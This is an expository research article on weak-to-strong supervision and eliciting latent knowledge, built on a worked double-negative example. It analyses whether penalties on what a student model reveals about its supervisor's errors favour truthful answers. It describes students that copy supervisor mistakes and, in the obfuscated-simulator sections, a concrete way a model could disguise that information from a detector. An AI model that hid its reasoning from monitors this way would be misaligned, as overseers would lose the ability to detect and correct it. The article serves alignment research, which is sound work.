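# Penalizing a student model for carrying information about its weak supervisor's errors

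## Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Most models that classify, rank or judge things learn from labels. A person or another model records an answer for each example, and training adjusts the new model until its answers match. Labellers make mistakes, and these cause a different kind of problem when the model in training (the student) is more capable than the labeller (its weak supervisor). Such a student may be able to work out both the right answer and the answer its supervisor will give, and ordinary training rewards it for giving the supervisor's answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that people will be weak supervisors of superhuman models, whose work they cannot fully check. One proposed remedy penalizes the student for carrying information about its supervisor's identity, beliefs or errors.

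In a hypothetical example, a supervisor marks 1,000 short statements as true or false, and half of them are true. The supervisor overlooks one of the negatives in a double negative, so it marks the true statement "It is not false that copper conducts electricity" as false. Double negatives appear in 200 of the statements, 100 true and 100 false, and the supervisor mislabels all of them. It labels the other 800 statements correctly. The weak label is *w*, the true label is *y*, and the error indicator *e* is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. In this example, *e* is 1 for the statements with a double negative and 0 for the rest.

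A truthful student, one that outputs *y*, matches 800 of the labels, while an imitator, which outputs *w*, matches all 1,000. Training compares outputs only with *w*, so it favors the imitator. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, shows by how much. The loss on each item is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the label. A student that can identify the true answer but can't predict the supervisor's errors does best by putting 80% on the true answer each time, which gives an average loss of −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits per item. The imitator can put nearly all its probability on the weak label, which brings its loss close to zero. Learning only part of the supervisor's habit also helps. A student that spots 150 of the 200 double negatives and copies the supervisor's errors on them matches 950 labels.

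A student can learn to predict its supervisor's errors because they follow a pattern. If the supervisor had erred on 200 statements at random, no rule would predict its errors on new statements, and the truth would be the best available guide to its next answer. Real supervisors do err in patterns. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had people rank portraits and told some of them to judge only image quality. Even between two real photographs, the raters tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. A student trained on such rankings can learn that preference as easily as it can learn about image quality.

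However, what a student learns depends on more than fit to the labels. A large pretrained model starts with some grasp of which statements are true, and EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes the result as a contest between evidence and prior. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. The student also inherits only the errors it can represent, according to the summary of existing theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026). Experiments are needed to measure how much the student still copies the supervisor's errors.

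### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns and colleagues study the question experimentally with two models of different sizes. They first fine-tune the small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels for a task and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune the larger model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model, the ceiling, on true labels to see how well the student could have done with perfect supervision. In their experiments, a GPT-2-level model supervises models up to GPT-4. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses the same arrangement with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as supervisor and a four-billion-parameter one as student.

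The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three performances are measured on test items with known true labels. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the ceiling model 95% and the student 86%, the student has recovered 6 of the 15 points and its PGR is 0.4. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that perfectly imitates the supervisor scores 0. Burns and colleagues reason that unlimited training on weak labels should produce a perfect imitator. Much recent theory tries to explain why this often does not happen. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that the strong model does more than imitate even though training explicitly fits it to the weak labels.

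A PGR of 0 does not prove imitation, though. Two students could each get 800 of the 1,000 statements right, one by repeating the supervisor's 200 mistakes and the other by handling every double negative correctly but making 200 mistakes elsewhere. Both would have a PGR of 0, but the first would agree with the supervisor on every statement and the second on only 600. We can tell them apart by counting how often each student gives the supervisor's answer on the statements the supervisor got wrong, as Burns and colleagues also do.

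They acknowledge that imitation of the supervisor may be easier to avoid in these experiments than when humans supervise future models. A future model that has read most of what people have written will probably represent human behaviour, mistakes included, in great detail, whereas today's large models have had little reason to learn how a particular small model behaves.

### Human simulators and direct translators

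Two years earlier the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, had described the same two possibilities in terms of what goes on inside the model. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a building's locks and traps to protect a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People watch the footage and answer the same questions, and their answers train the reporter.

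This can produce two very different reporters. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator reproduces the inference a person would make from the actions and predicted footage alone, and reports that person's conclusion. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the case of a thief who steals the diamond and hacks the camera to show it in place. The human simulator answers that the diamond is still on its pedestal, and the direct translator answers that it is not.

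If the human answers are flawless, both reporters fit them equally well, and training chooses between them on other grounds, such as simpler or faster computation. If the humans ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits better, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues thought the tie was the harder problem, since they saw several ways to reduce or tolerate mistakes. But they had tiny error rates in mind. They reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is harmless. A supervisor that gets one statement in five wrong has a far higher error rate than that.

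An imitator need not be a human simulator, because "imitator" describes a student's outputs, whereas "human simulator" describes how a reporter arrives at them. For example, a student can copy the supervisor of the 1,000 statements by working out whether each statement is true and flipping its answer whenever the statement contains a double negative. A search for whatever predicts *e* would find this rule, but a search for something resembling a model of a person would miss it, because following the rule doesn't require modeling anyone's beliefs.

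### The general form of the penalty

Several entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prize proposed to catch the human simulator by the knowledge it needs. They would train an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal state, and penalize the reporter when the auxiliary model does well. In general terms the student then minimizes

loss on the weak labels + λ × (information the student carries about the supervisor)

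The number λ sets how heavily the second term counts relative to the first. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. When λ is very high, the student minimizes the total loss by giving the same answer to every input, because a constant answer carries no information about the supervisor's errors. Christiano and colleagues write their proposals in the same form, with quantities such as complexity or computation time in the second term.

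This form of loss predates its use in alignment. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) trained digit recognizers on images in which each digit had its own typical colour, and added to the loss λ times the information that the network's features held about colour. The labels were correct, so a network that ignored colour was still trained towards the right answer. With a weak supervisor, the first term still trains the student to match *w*, including its mistakes. Reward models, which learn to score answers from human preferences, are a closer match, because the human raters are themselves swayed by such things as the length of an answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) penalizes information about these things.

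"Information about the supervisor" can mean at least three things, each requiring different data. The first is the supervisor's identity, which matters when several people or models share the labelling and requires only a record of who labelled what. The second is its beliefs, meaning what it would answer, which are available wherever there is a weak label. The third is its errors. Determining *e* requires knowing *y*, so a penalty on errors needs trusted labels, a usually small set of examples whose true answers are known.

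The penalty can also apply to different parts of the student. Its outputs are the obvious place, but another is its activations, the numbers, often thousands per layer, that a neural network computes between input and output. To find out what activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property from them. EleutherAI, for instance, fitted simple probes to the middle layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe for *e* in the running example would have to exceed 80% accuracy, because always guessing "no error" achieves that. An adversary is a probe that keeps learning while the student trains against it, often through gradient reversal, which flips the adversary's training signal before it reaches the student. Concept-erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE instead edit the activations directly.

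The output is a function of the activations, so it cannot hold more information about the supervisor than they do, as Li and colleagues note in justifying a penalty on the last hidden layer. Removing information about *e* from the activations at a layer through which everything passes therefore removes it from the outputs too. Removing it from the outputs does not guarantee that it is gone from the activations. In the example, a student that understands double negatives has to register that one is present, so its activations will probably reveal *e* even if every answer it gives is true.

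A third place to apply the penalty is the residual, the weak label minus the student's prediction. For the truthful student, the residual is the supervisor's error. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) penalizes any dependence between the residual and the input, assuming that labels equal the truth plus noise unrelated to the input. Patterned errors break that assumption. In this example, the truthful student's residual is non-zero on exactly the double negatives, so it depends on the input. The penalty would therefore favour the imitator, whose residual is zero everywhere.

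### Measuring what the student reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The error indicator *e* has an entropy of 0.72 bits, less than a fair coin's because "no error" is a good guess. Mutual information is how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a student's activations reveal whether a statement contains a double negative, they reduce uncertainty about *e* from 0.72 bits to zero, so the mutual information between the activations and *e* is 0.72 bits.

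Correlation is a cruder measure than mutual information. If a supervisor errs on very short and very long statements but not on medium-length ones, the correlation between length and error can be zero even though length predicts the errors well. Mutual information detects such relationships, but computing it exactly requires the full joint distribution, which is unknown for a large network. Both Kim and colleagues and Li and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the unwanted property and use its success as a proxy.

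Two variables are independent when their mutual information is zero. They are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no information about the other. University of Toronto teaching slides illustrate the two conditions with an advertisement for software engineers. Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a group are software engineers, and that the advertisement goes to all the engineers and nobody else. Whether someone sees it then depends on gender, but is independent of gender given profession, because men and women in the same profession are treated alike.

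For weak supervision the third thing is the true label. These are the bits that each student's outputs share with the supervisor's labels and errors in the running example:

| Student | With *w* | With *e* | With *w*, given *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitator | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |

The truthful student shares 0.28 bits with the weak label only because the supervisor is usually right, and requiring full independence from *w* would penalize it for that. Requiring independence from *e* instead would let the imitator pass. The imitator says "true" on half of the supervisor's errors and half of the supervisor's correct labels, so its answers alone don't reveal where the errors are. Only the last column separates the two students as intended, but computing it requires the true labels, which the training data has only for the trusted examples.

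## The worst-case argument that a student could hide its model of the supervisor

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest that produced proposals to penalize a reporter for helping to predict people. The contest received 197 entries and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. One family of entries aimed for a reporter that does not help predict what a human will believe. A human simulator presumably contains some description of how a person thinks, which a direct translator does not need, so comparing a reporter with a model that reliably predicts people might show which kind it is.

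Besides the auxiliary model that reads the reporter's activations, entrants suggested two ways to make the comparison. The first is to measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well, assuming that a human simulator is already close to doing so. The second is to look for structural similarities between the reporter and an accurate predictor of human behaviour.

All three require "predicting the human" to differ from answering well. The ELK training set contains only questions that people can answer confidently. If people answer them correctly, a direct translator also predicts their answers perfectly and receives the same penalty as a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center suggests testing instead on questions where people are unsure, or on other behaviour, such as people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

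A weak supervisor's mistakes allow a more direct test, because the weak label differs from the truth on the mislabelled items. A penalty applied only to those items would target imitation, but finding them requires trusted labels.

### The mind-blindness proposal

Calvin McCarter's entry, which received an honorable mention, builds a full training procedure around the auxiliary model. McCarter wants the reporter to be "mind-blind", meaning that nothing in its internal state should help to simulate a person. The procedure has four parts:

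1. A separate network, trained openly as a human simulator, takes the predictor's internal account of what is going on and a question about what a person believes. It learns to predict the explanation that the person would give.
2. The reporter learns to answer questions about the world correctly, as before.
3. A detector reads the reporter's activations and learns to predict the human simulator's activations from them.
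4. The reporter trains against the detector, so that its answers stay accurate while the detector's predictions get worse.

The detector predicts the simulator's activations, not just its final output, because a reporter could easily hide its model of human beliefs from a test of the output alone. It could answer every question about those beliefs incorrectly and still use them to answer questions about the diamond. The activations include the intermediate steps of the simulation, so if the reporter goes through similar steps, the detector can use them to predict the activations.

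But an honest reporter shares some of these steps. To predict the supervisor's label for "It is not false that copper conducts electricity", a network has to identify what the sentence is about and detect the double negative. It also has to judge whether statements without a double negative are true, because the supervisor labels those correctly. An honest reporter does all of this too, so the detector would penalize it for these steps. To avoid that, the detector could predict only the part of the simulator's activations that isn't explained by the true answer and other shared content, but this again requires trusted labels.

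### The obfuscated human simulator

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a disguised human simulator. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to another task. If training produces this version of the human simulator, its activations don't help the auxiliary model. The other two comparisons also fail, because the disguised simulator need not resemble an ordinary predictor of people or be a small change away from one.

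Suppose that a student marks double negatives with an activation that is 1 when one is present and 0 otherwise. A detector will find that quickly, but the student could disguise the mark by using two activations instead. The first is 1 when the statement has an even number of letters. The second is 1 when the statement has either an even number of letters or a double negative, but not both. If letter counts are even for half the statements with double negatives and half of those without, neither activation alone carries any information about double negatives. A later layer can still recover the mark by checking whether the two activations differ. A detector that examines both together can do the same, so the student would need a more elaborate disguise to evade it.

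Indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique from cryptography, is an extreme version of such hiding. It rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart. The Alignment Research Center notes that many researchers consider this possible, and that an outsider could then use the reporter only by asking it questions. It adds that simpler forms of obfuscation would defeat every contest entry.

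Obfuscation doesn't remove the information about the supervisor's errors. In the example, the two activations together still share 0.72 bits with the error indicator *e*, as the single activation did. A penalty on exact mutual information would therefore penalize an imitator that hides its model of the supervisor, but also any truthful student that represents double negatives. A trained detector measures only the information it can extract.

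Training the detector for longer doesn't solve the problem, because an auxiliary model with enough training can learn to predict people from scratch, whatever reporter it has access to. The test therefore has to measure how much the reporter's activations speed up this learning. If undoing the disguise takes more work than starting from scratch, the activations don't speed it up at all, and the test can't distinguish the obfuscated simulator from a direct translator.

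The argument also has a premise about cost:

cost of simulating the human + cost of hiding the simulation < cost of translating honestly

"Cost" here means complexity, computation time or anything else that training tends to keep low. The Alignment Research Center assumes that simulating a human is so much simpler and faster than honest translation that a simulator could add the disguise and still be simpler and faster. Christiano and colleagues explain that such a gap could arise because the size of a human simulator depends on how people think, whereas a translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the predictor reasons in terms of low-level physics, working out how many people are in a room could take a long chain of definitions, from fields to atoms to molecules to solid objects. They concede that this example is not very realistic. They are also more hopeful about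 penalizing computation time than complexity, because a translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made.

The argument relies less on this premise when the supervisor is weak. An imitator fits a mistaken supervisor's labels better than a truthful student does, so it does not also have to use fewer resources. Training favors the imitator if its better fit outweighs the extra resources it needs to predict the mistakes and disguise how it does so.

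But even if a student hides its internal workings, its answers can still be checked against trusted labels. If those labels include double negatives, a student that imitates the supervisor will get those items wrong, however well its activations hide the reason. This check is impossible in ELK's hardest cases, which involve tampering that no human can detect. With a weak supervisor, it is available for the kinds of mistake that the trusted labels cover.

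### Compressing what the reporter sees

In another family of entries, from Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and from an entrant called "P", a compressor summarizes the predictor's internal state before the reporter uses it. As the Alignment Research Center describes the idea, the summary must still be good enough to answer many questions, and training either keeps it as short as possible or penalizes the compressor whenever another model can reconstruct the camera footage from it. Without the footage, the reporter has trouble working out what a person watching it would believe. For instance, if a thief has hacked the camera, the summary might record that the diamond is gone but omit the image that would fool a viewer.

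The counterexample puts the human simulator inside the compressor, which still has access to everything. The compressor works out how likely a person would consider each set of answers, then encodes the answers in as few bits as possible by giving short codes to the sets the person finds likely. The resulting summary carries no information beyond the answers, and it reproduces the person's errors. It is also shorter than an honest summary because it can omit every detail that would mean nothing to the person.

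The same problem arises in the example if we compress each statement to a single bit. The bit could record the true label or the weak label, and neither is enough on its own to tell where the supervisor errs. A penalty on information about *e* is therefore the same for both, but the weak label fits the training labels better.

The Alignment Research Center is less sure of this counterexample than of obfuscation. The most straightforward way to find the ideal code is to go through every possible world, which is not feasible, and it is a further pessimistic assumption that a shortcut requiring little computation exists. The Center expects that the best compressor in practice would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. The contest gave prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples already on its list. The compression entries won prizes, while the entries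 open to obfuscation received honorable mentions. The difficulty of the computation offers less protection when the supervisor has simple habits, though, because a compressor can flip its bit on double negatives without searching through possible worlds.

### How likely training is to find a disguise

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines a counterexample as a concrete "way the world could be" in which a training strategy would fail. An entrant can answer a counterexample by changing the strategy or by showing that the supposed world is impossible or inconsistent. Showing that it is improbable is not enough, because Christiano and colleagues require a strategy to work in every such case "regardless of how likely that is". They chose this standard because they fear that methods suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop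 replacements.

The obfuscated simulator therefore shows that penalizing a student for carrying information about its supervisor is not guaranteed to work. It does not show how often the penalty fails, and the contest involved no training runs that could have measured this.

McCarter argues that detecting a simulator of the supervisor is more likely to work in practice than the counterexample suggests. A reporter's answers can easily conceal the simulator, and its weights may even appear not to contain one. But the reporter has to run the simulation when it processes a real input, and McCarter expects that to be harder to hide. This is a plausible reason to inspect activations as well as weights. However, McCarter had not fully checked the proposal against the known counterexamples, and the two-activation disguise works on real inputs.

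Commenters on the contest results also doubted that training would find a perfect disguise. One pointed to the time and storage that cryptographic obfuscation requires. In a 2017 benchmark, obfuscating a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of output. The same commenter argued that a network's activations take the form they do because later layers have to read them, so another network should be able to learn to read them too.

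The reply in that discussion accepted that gradient descent can learn to use an obfuscated reporter's activations. But the penalty can distinguish the disguised simulator from a direct translator only if the simulator is easier to turn into a working predictor of people. The reply also held that obfuscation might multiply the resources a program needs by only a constant factor, which a large enough gap between simulation and translation would outweigh.

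The commenters' case seems strong against cryptographic obfuscation, which ordinary training has no obvious way to produce, but it is weaker against simple disguises. The layers that scramble a signal train together with the layers that unscramble it, while the detector has to learn the code separately. A student trained against a detector also doesn't need to find a disguise by luck, because adversarial training rewards any change that makes the detector fail, whether the change removes the information or just hides it from the detector.

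Another commenter proposed blinding the predictor instead of the reporter, arguing that an obfuscated human simulator would be bad at predicting what the camera shows. This is harder to apply to a language model, because it was first trained to predict what people write, which rewards modeling people.

### An impossibility theorem that leaves activations out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize ELK and prove that some training strategies cannot guarantee honesty. They represent the world as a causal diagram that includes the agent's answers, the facts it is asked about, and an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an "evaluation simulator", their general term for the human simulator.

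One of their theorems covers an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside training. For example, an engineer might label ordinary code correctly but later miss subtle bugs that someone has planted. If the training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that earn the maximum training reward, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

This theorem doesn't cover a penalty on activations, because such a penalty is meant to make training favour one of those agents. The formalism doesn't cover it either. Friedl and colleagues define an agent entirely by how it answers under each set of conditions, so two students that always give the same answers count as the same agent, whatever happens inside them. They name feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, as a direction for future research. Christiano and colleagues had also concluded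 that a penalty would have to use more than a reporter's behaviour. The theorem regains some force if obfuscation works, because training then no longer favours an honest agent over a disguised simulator that incurs no more penalty.

Another of their theorems is closer to weak supervision. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer, given what the agent can observe, differs from its best guess about the truth. The supervisor's errors on double negatives are learnable, but random errors on a fifth of the statements would not be.

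Training a truthful student may still be possible, but a student that imitates the supervisor fits the weak labels better, so any penalty that favours the truthful student has to outweigh that advantage.

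## Calculating what the penalty rewards and what it costs

In simple cases, we can calculate by hand whether a penalty is larger for the imitator, and whether the difference is enough to outweigh the imitator's better fit. We calculated the figures for these cases from the definitions of entropy and mutual information rather than taking them from published results.

### Two supervisors with the same error rate

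Supervisor A, from the running example, makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 statements, half on true statements and half on false ones. Supervisor B also makes 200 mistakes, but all on true statements. It marks anything unfamiliar as false, so it rejects 40% of the true statements.

Suppose that an adversary sees only the student's answer and tries to predict the error indicator *e*. With supervisor A, neither student's answers help.

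With supervisor B, the answers do help the adversary, and the truthful student's answers help more. When the truthful student answers "false", the supervisor is always right, and when it answers "true", the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time. This gives the adversary 0.236 bits of information about the supervisor's errors. The imitator answers "true" 300 times, always correctly, and "false" 700 times, 200 of them wrongly, which gives the adversary 0.118 bits. The penalty is therefore twice as high for the truthful student as for the imitator.

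But if the adversary also receives the true label *y*, it can identify every supervisor error by comparing the imitator's answer with *y*. The truthful student's answer gives it no new information.

| Supervisor | Student | Bits about *e* from the answer alone | Bits about *e* from the answer, given *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Truthful student | 0 | 0 |
| A | Imitator | 0 | 0.722 |
| B | Truthful student | 0.236 | 0 |
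| B | Imitator | 0.118 | 0.485 |

The last figure is lower for B than for A because *y* alone already reveals that B made no mistakes on the false statements.

The adversary's accuracy doesn't show these differences. Without *y*, its best guess is "no error" whatever the student answers, which is right 80% of the time in all four cases. So the adversary has to output probabilities, and its score has to depend on them.

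When the penalty ignores *y*, no weight λ makes the truthful student score better than both the imitator and a student that always gives the same answer. With supervisor A, the imitator has no loss and no penalty, so nothing can beat it. With supervisor B, the truthful student has a loss of 0.485 bits and a penalty of 0.236λ, while the imitator has no loss and a penalty of 0.118λ. The student that always gives the same answer has a loss of 0.881 bits and no penalty, so it beats the imitator when λ exceeds about 7.5.

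### The weight at which truth wins

If the adversary does receive *y*, we can calculate how large λ has to be. Let *s* be the student's output, meaning the probability it gives to the label "true". The student's average loss can't be lower than H(w|s), the uncertainty about the weak label that remains once we know *s*. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) proves the general fact behind this, which is that the lowest achievable cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy. Learning *y* as well can only reduce the uncertainty, so

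loss ≥ H(w|s) ≥ H(w|s,y) = H(w|y) − I(s;w|y)

Here I(s;w|y) is the information that the output carries about the weak label beyond what the true label reveals. For anyone who knows *y*, learning *w* and learning *e* amount to the same thing, because there are only two possible labels and an error means that *w* is the other one. The penalty λI(s;e|y) therefore equals λI(s;w|y), and adding it to both sides gives

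loss + λI(s;e|y) ≥ H(w|y) + (λ − 1)I(s;w|y)

Each bit the student carries about its supervisor's errors can save at most one bit of loss and adds λ bits of penalty. If λ is below 1, the right-hand side is lowest when the student carries as much of this information as possible, and the imitator reaches that minimum. If λ is above 1, the right-hand side is lowest when the student carries none, and the truthful student reaches that minimum. With supervisor A and λ = 0.5, the imitator's total is 0.361 bits and the truthful student's is 0.722. With λ = 2, the imitator's total rises to 1.444 bits and the truthful student's stays at 0.722. The threshold is also 1 for supervisor B and for any other error rate or split of errors between the classes.

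A very high λ is harmless in this case. The truthful student incurs no penalty and fits the labels better than a constant answer does, so it remains the best choice however large λ becomes. This depends on conditioning the penalty on *y*. A penalty on I(s;w), all the student's information about the weak label, also has its threshold at 1, but above it the best student gives a constant answer, because even the truthful student carries some information about *w*.

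"Truthful" has a slightly weaker meaning here than before. The calculation shows that the best student's output depends only on the true label, but its more probable answer can still be wrong. If a supervisor labeled 60% of the true statements false and made no other errors, the best-fitting student of this kind would give "true" a probability of 40% on true statements and 0% on false ones. These outputs would separate the two perfectly, but a 50% cut-off would classify every statement as false. A few trusted labels would be enough to set a better cut-off.

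The same inequality applies to a penalty on activations, but the truthful student can only reach the minimum at a layer that holds *y* without revealing *e*. The final layer can do this, but an earlier layer may not be able to, because the student has to register a double negative before it can work out whether the statement is true. At such a layer, the truthful student carries the same 0.722 bits as the imitator and so receives the same penalty, and the imitator's better fit gives it the lower loss at every λ. This is a reason to apply the penalty late in the network.

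Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, discuss a similar cancellation for random labelling errors. They start from an existing decomposition of the expected cross-entropy in which one term rewards a network for storing information about its training labels that the inputs don't provide. Adding that information as a penalty with a weight of 1 cancels the reward exactly. They couldn't compute the penalty directly, so they limited the information in the training gradients instead. In one test, they changed 80% of the labels on images of handwritten digits to random wrong ones. Their network did well on clean images and matched only 20% of the training labels, as expected of a network that had learned the digits and none of the noise.

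However, their penalty would be zero for a student that imitates supervisor A, because A's label for a statement depends only on the statement and so contains no information beyond the input. Detecting patterned errors requires comparing the labels with the truth.

This makes the need for *y* the calculation's most restrictive assumption. If only 50 of the 1,000 statements have trusted labels, the penalty can be computed only on those 50. If training sums the losses instead of averaging them, λ would have to exceed 20 to have the same effect. A student that can recognize the trusted statements could also answer truthfully on those and imitate its supervisor on the rest.

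### Adversaries that find only part of the information

The threshold of 1 also assumes a perfect adversary. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this ideal case for an encoder trained with a predictor, which performs the task, and a discriminator, which tries to recover an unwanted attribute from the encoder's output. If the predictor and the discriminator are both optimal, the encoder minimizes the uncertainty about the task label minus a weight times the uncertainty about the attribute.

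When the attribute is irrelevant to the task, as lighting is to a person's identity, both terms can reach their best values together and the weight makes no difference. There is a tradeoff between them if the attribute helps with the task. Weak labels always create this tradeoff, because the student is trained to predict labels that include the supervisor's errors. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues used weights of 1 for fairness tasks, 2 for face recognition and 8 for translation.

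A real adversary misses some of the information, so its score understates how much the student carries. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes some of the error in adversarial methods to this shortfall and suggests that training the adversary for longer might help. If an adversary finds a fixed fraction *r* of the information, the effective penalty is rλ and the threshold for λ becomes 1/r. For example, λ must be above 2 if the adversary finds half the information, and above 10 if it finds a tenth.

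An imitator can reduce this fraction, though, by disguising its information about double negatives. If the adversary detects none of that information, no value of λ favors truthful answers over imitation.

The usual settings for gradient reversal don't leave room for any of this. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which proposed the method, uses it to make a network's features look alike for labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another. To keep the adversary's noisy early signal from disrupting training, λ rises according to the formula

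λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point, but it never quite reaches 1. This worked well for images: accuracy on digits blended into color photographs rose from 57% to 81%. In that setting, though, the task labels were correct and didn't reward the network for knowing where an image came from. With weak labels, the same schedule would leave imitation optimal from beginning to end, even against a perfect adversary that knew *y*.

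The schedule is still in use. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) describes it as part of the standard method. The paper also warns that results can depend on the schedule and on the adversary's strength relative to the network it trains against. A poor balance can make the network worse than one trained without an adversary.

### Penalties on the residual

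A penalty on predictable residuals, like the one in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, needs no true labels, but it favors the imitator, whose residual is always 0. With labels coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, the truthful student's residual under supervisor A is −1 on the 100 true statements that A rejects, +1 on the 100 false statements that A accepts, and 0 on the rest. This residual is entirely predictable from the statement and carries 0.922 bits of information. The penalty pushes in the same direction as the loss on the weak labels, because the student could use any pattern left in the residual to fit its supervisor better. Raising λ therefore increases the imitator's advantage.

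A milder requirement is that the residual should carry no information about which supervisor labelled the item. This needs several supervisors and a record of who labelled what, but no trusted labels. Suppose a supervisor C makes as many mistakes as A on each class, but on long statements instead of double negatives, and no long statement contains a double negative. A and C each label a random half of the data. The truthful student's residual is 0 on 80% of each supervisor's items, −1 on 10% and +1 on 10%, so it carries no information about the labeller. A student that imitates A has a residual of 0 on all of A's items but disagrees with 40% of C's labels, so its residual carries 0.236 bits about the labeller.

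The two students match the same share of the labels, 80% overall, so even a small penalty favors the truthful one here. But a student that recognizes both patterns can fit the labels better than either by giving each answer a probability of 50% whenever A and C would disagree. Its residual doesn't reveal the labeller either. A third supervisor with a different blind spot would resolve these cases, because two of the three labels on each disputed statement would then be correct.

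Penalizing differences in the average residual between A's items and C's would not detect a student that imitates A, because its positive and negative disagreements with C cancel out. Comparing the average squared residual would detect it, since that is 0 on A's items and 0.4 on C's, compared with 0.2 on both for the truthful student. Anchor regression, a method for making predictions that hold up across different environments, penalizes only differences in the average residual, as *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) explains, so it would miss the imitating student if we treated each supervisor as an environment. One of the tests in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) would miss it too, because it checks whether the average residual varies between environments.

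Supervisors A and B present the opposite problem, because even the truthful student can't satisfy the requirement. A calls half of the statements true and B calls 30% of them true. If each labels a random half of the data, a student that doesn't know who the labeller is will have the same average output on both halves, so its average residuals will differ by 0.2 whatever it has learned. *Anchor regression* (2018) includes a corresponding condition for its own setting. At its greatest strength, the method makes residuals follow the same distribution under the shifts it considers only if some predictor can achieve this.

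Even when the requirement can be met, it doesn't stop the student from copying mistakes that all the supervisors share. If A and C both misread double negatives, a student can copy that mistake without its residual revealing anything about who labelled the item. Li and Cai prove more generally, for squared loss, that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not the error they share.

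### Disagreement with the supervisor as a measure of improvement

A theorem seems at first to offer a more hopeful view of the residual. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

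Both errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels.

The theorem has four assumptions. The task is to predict a number, and training uses squared loss. The student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning any weighted average of two allowed functions is also allowed. The set is convex when only the last linear layer of a network is trained. One of the allowed functions must equal the truth, and the student must find the allowed function that best fits the weak labels over the whole distribution of inputs. A second version of the theorem relaxes the last two assumptions and adds error terms, which shrink as the student can approximate the truth more closely and as it trains on more weak labels.

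The proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The student is the point in the convex set closest to the weak labels, and the truth is another point in that set, so the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside the set. If that line made an acute angle with the direction from the student to the weak labels, a small step along it would reach a point closer to the weak labels than the student, which is impossible. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

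Supervisor A's average squared error is 0.20. A student that can represent whether a statement is true, but not whether it contains a double negative, fits A's labels best by predicting 0.8 for true statements and 0.2 for false ones. Its misfit is 0.16 and its error is 0.04, which is exactly A's error minus the misfit. A student that can also represent double negatives reproduces A's labels. Its misfit is 0 and its error is 0.20, so the theorem holds for this student too but guarantees no improvement over A.

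The theorem also doesn't imply that training should push a student to disagree with its weak supervisor. It applies to the student that fits the weak labels best, and a penalty generally produces a different student. For example, a student that predicts 0.5 for every statement has a misfit of 0.25, and its error would have to be negative if the theorem applied to it.

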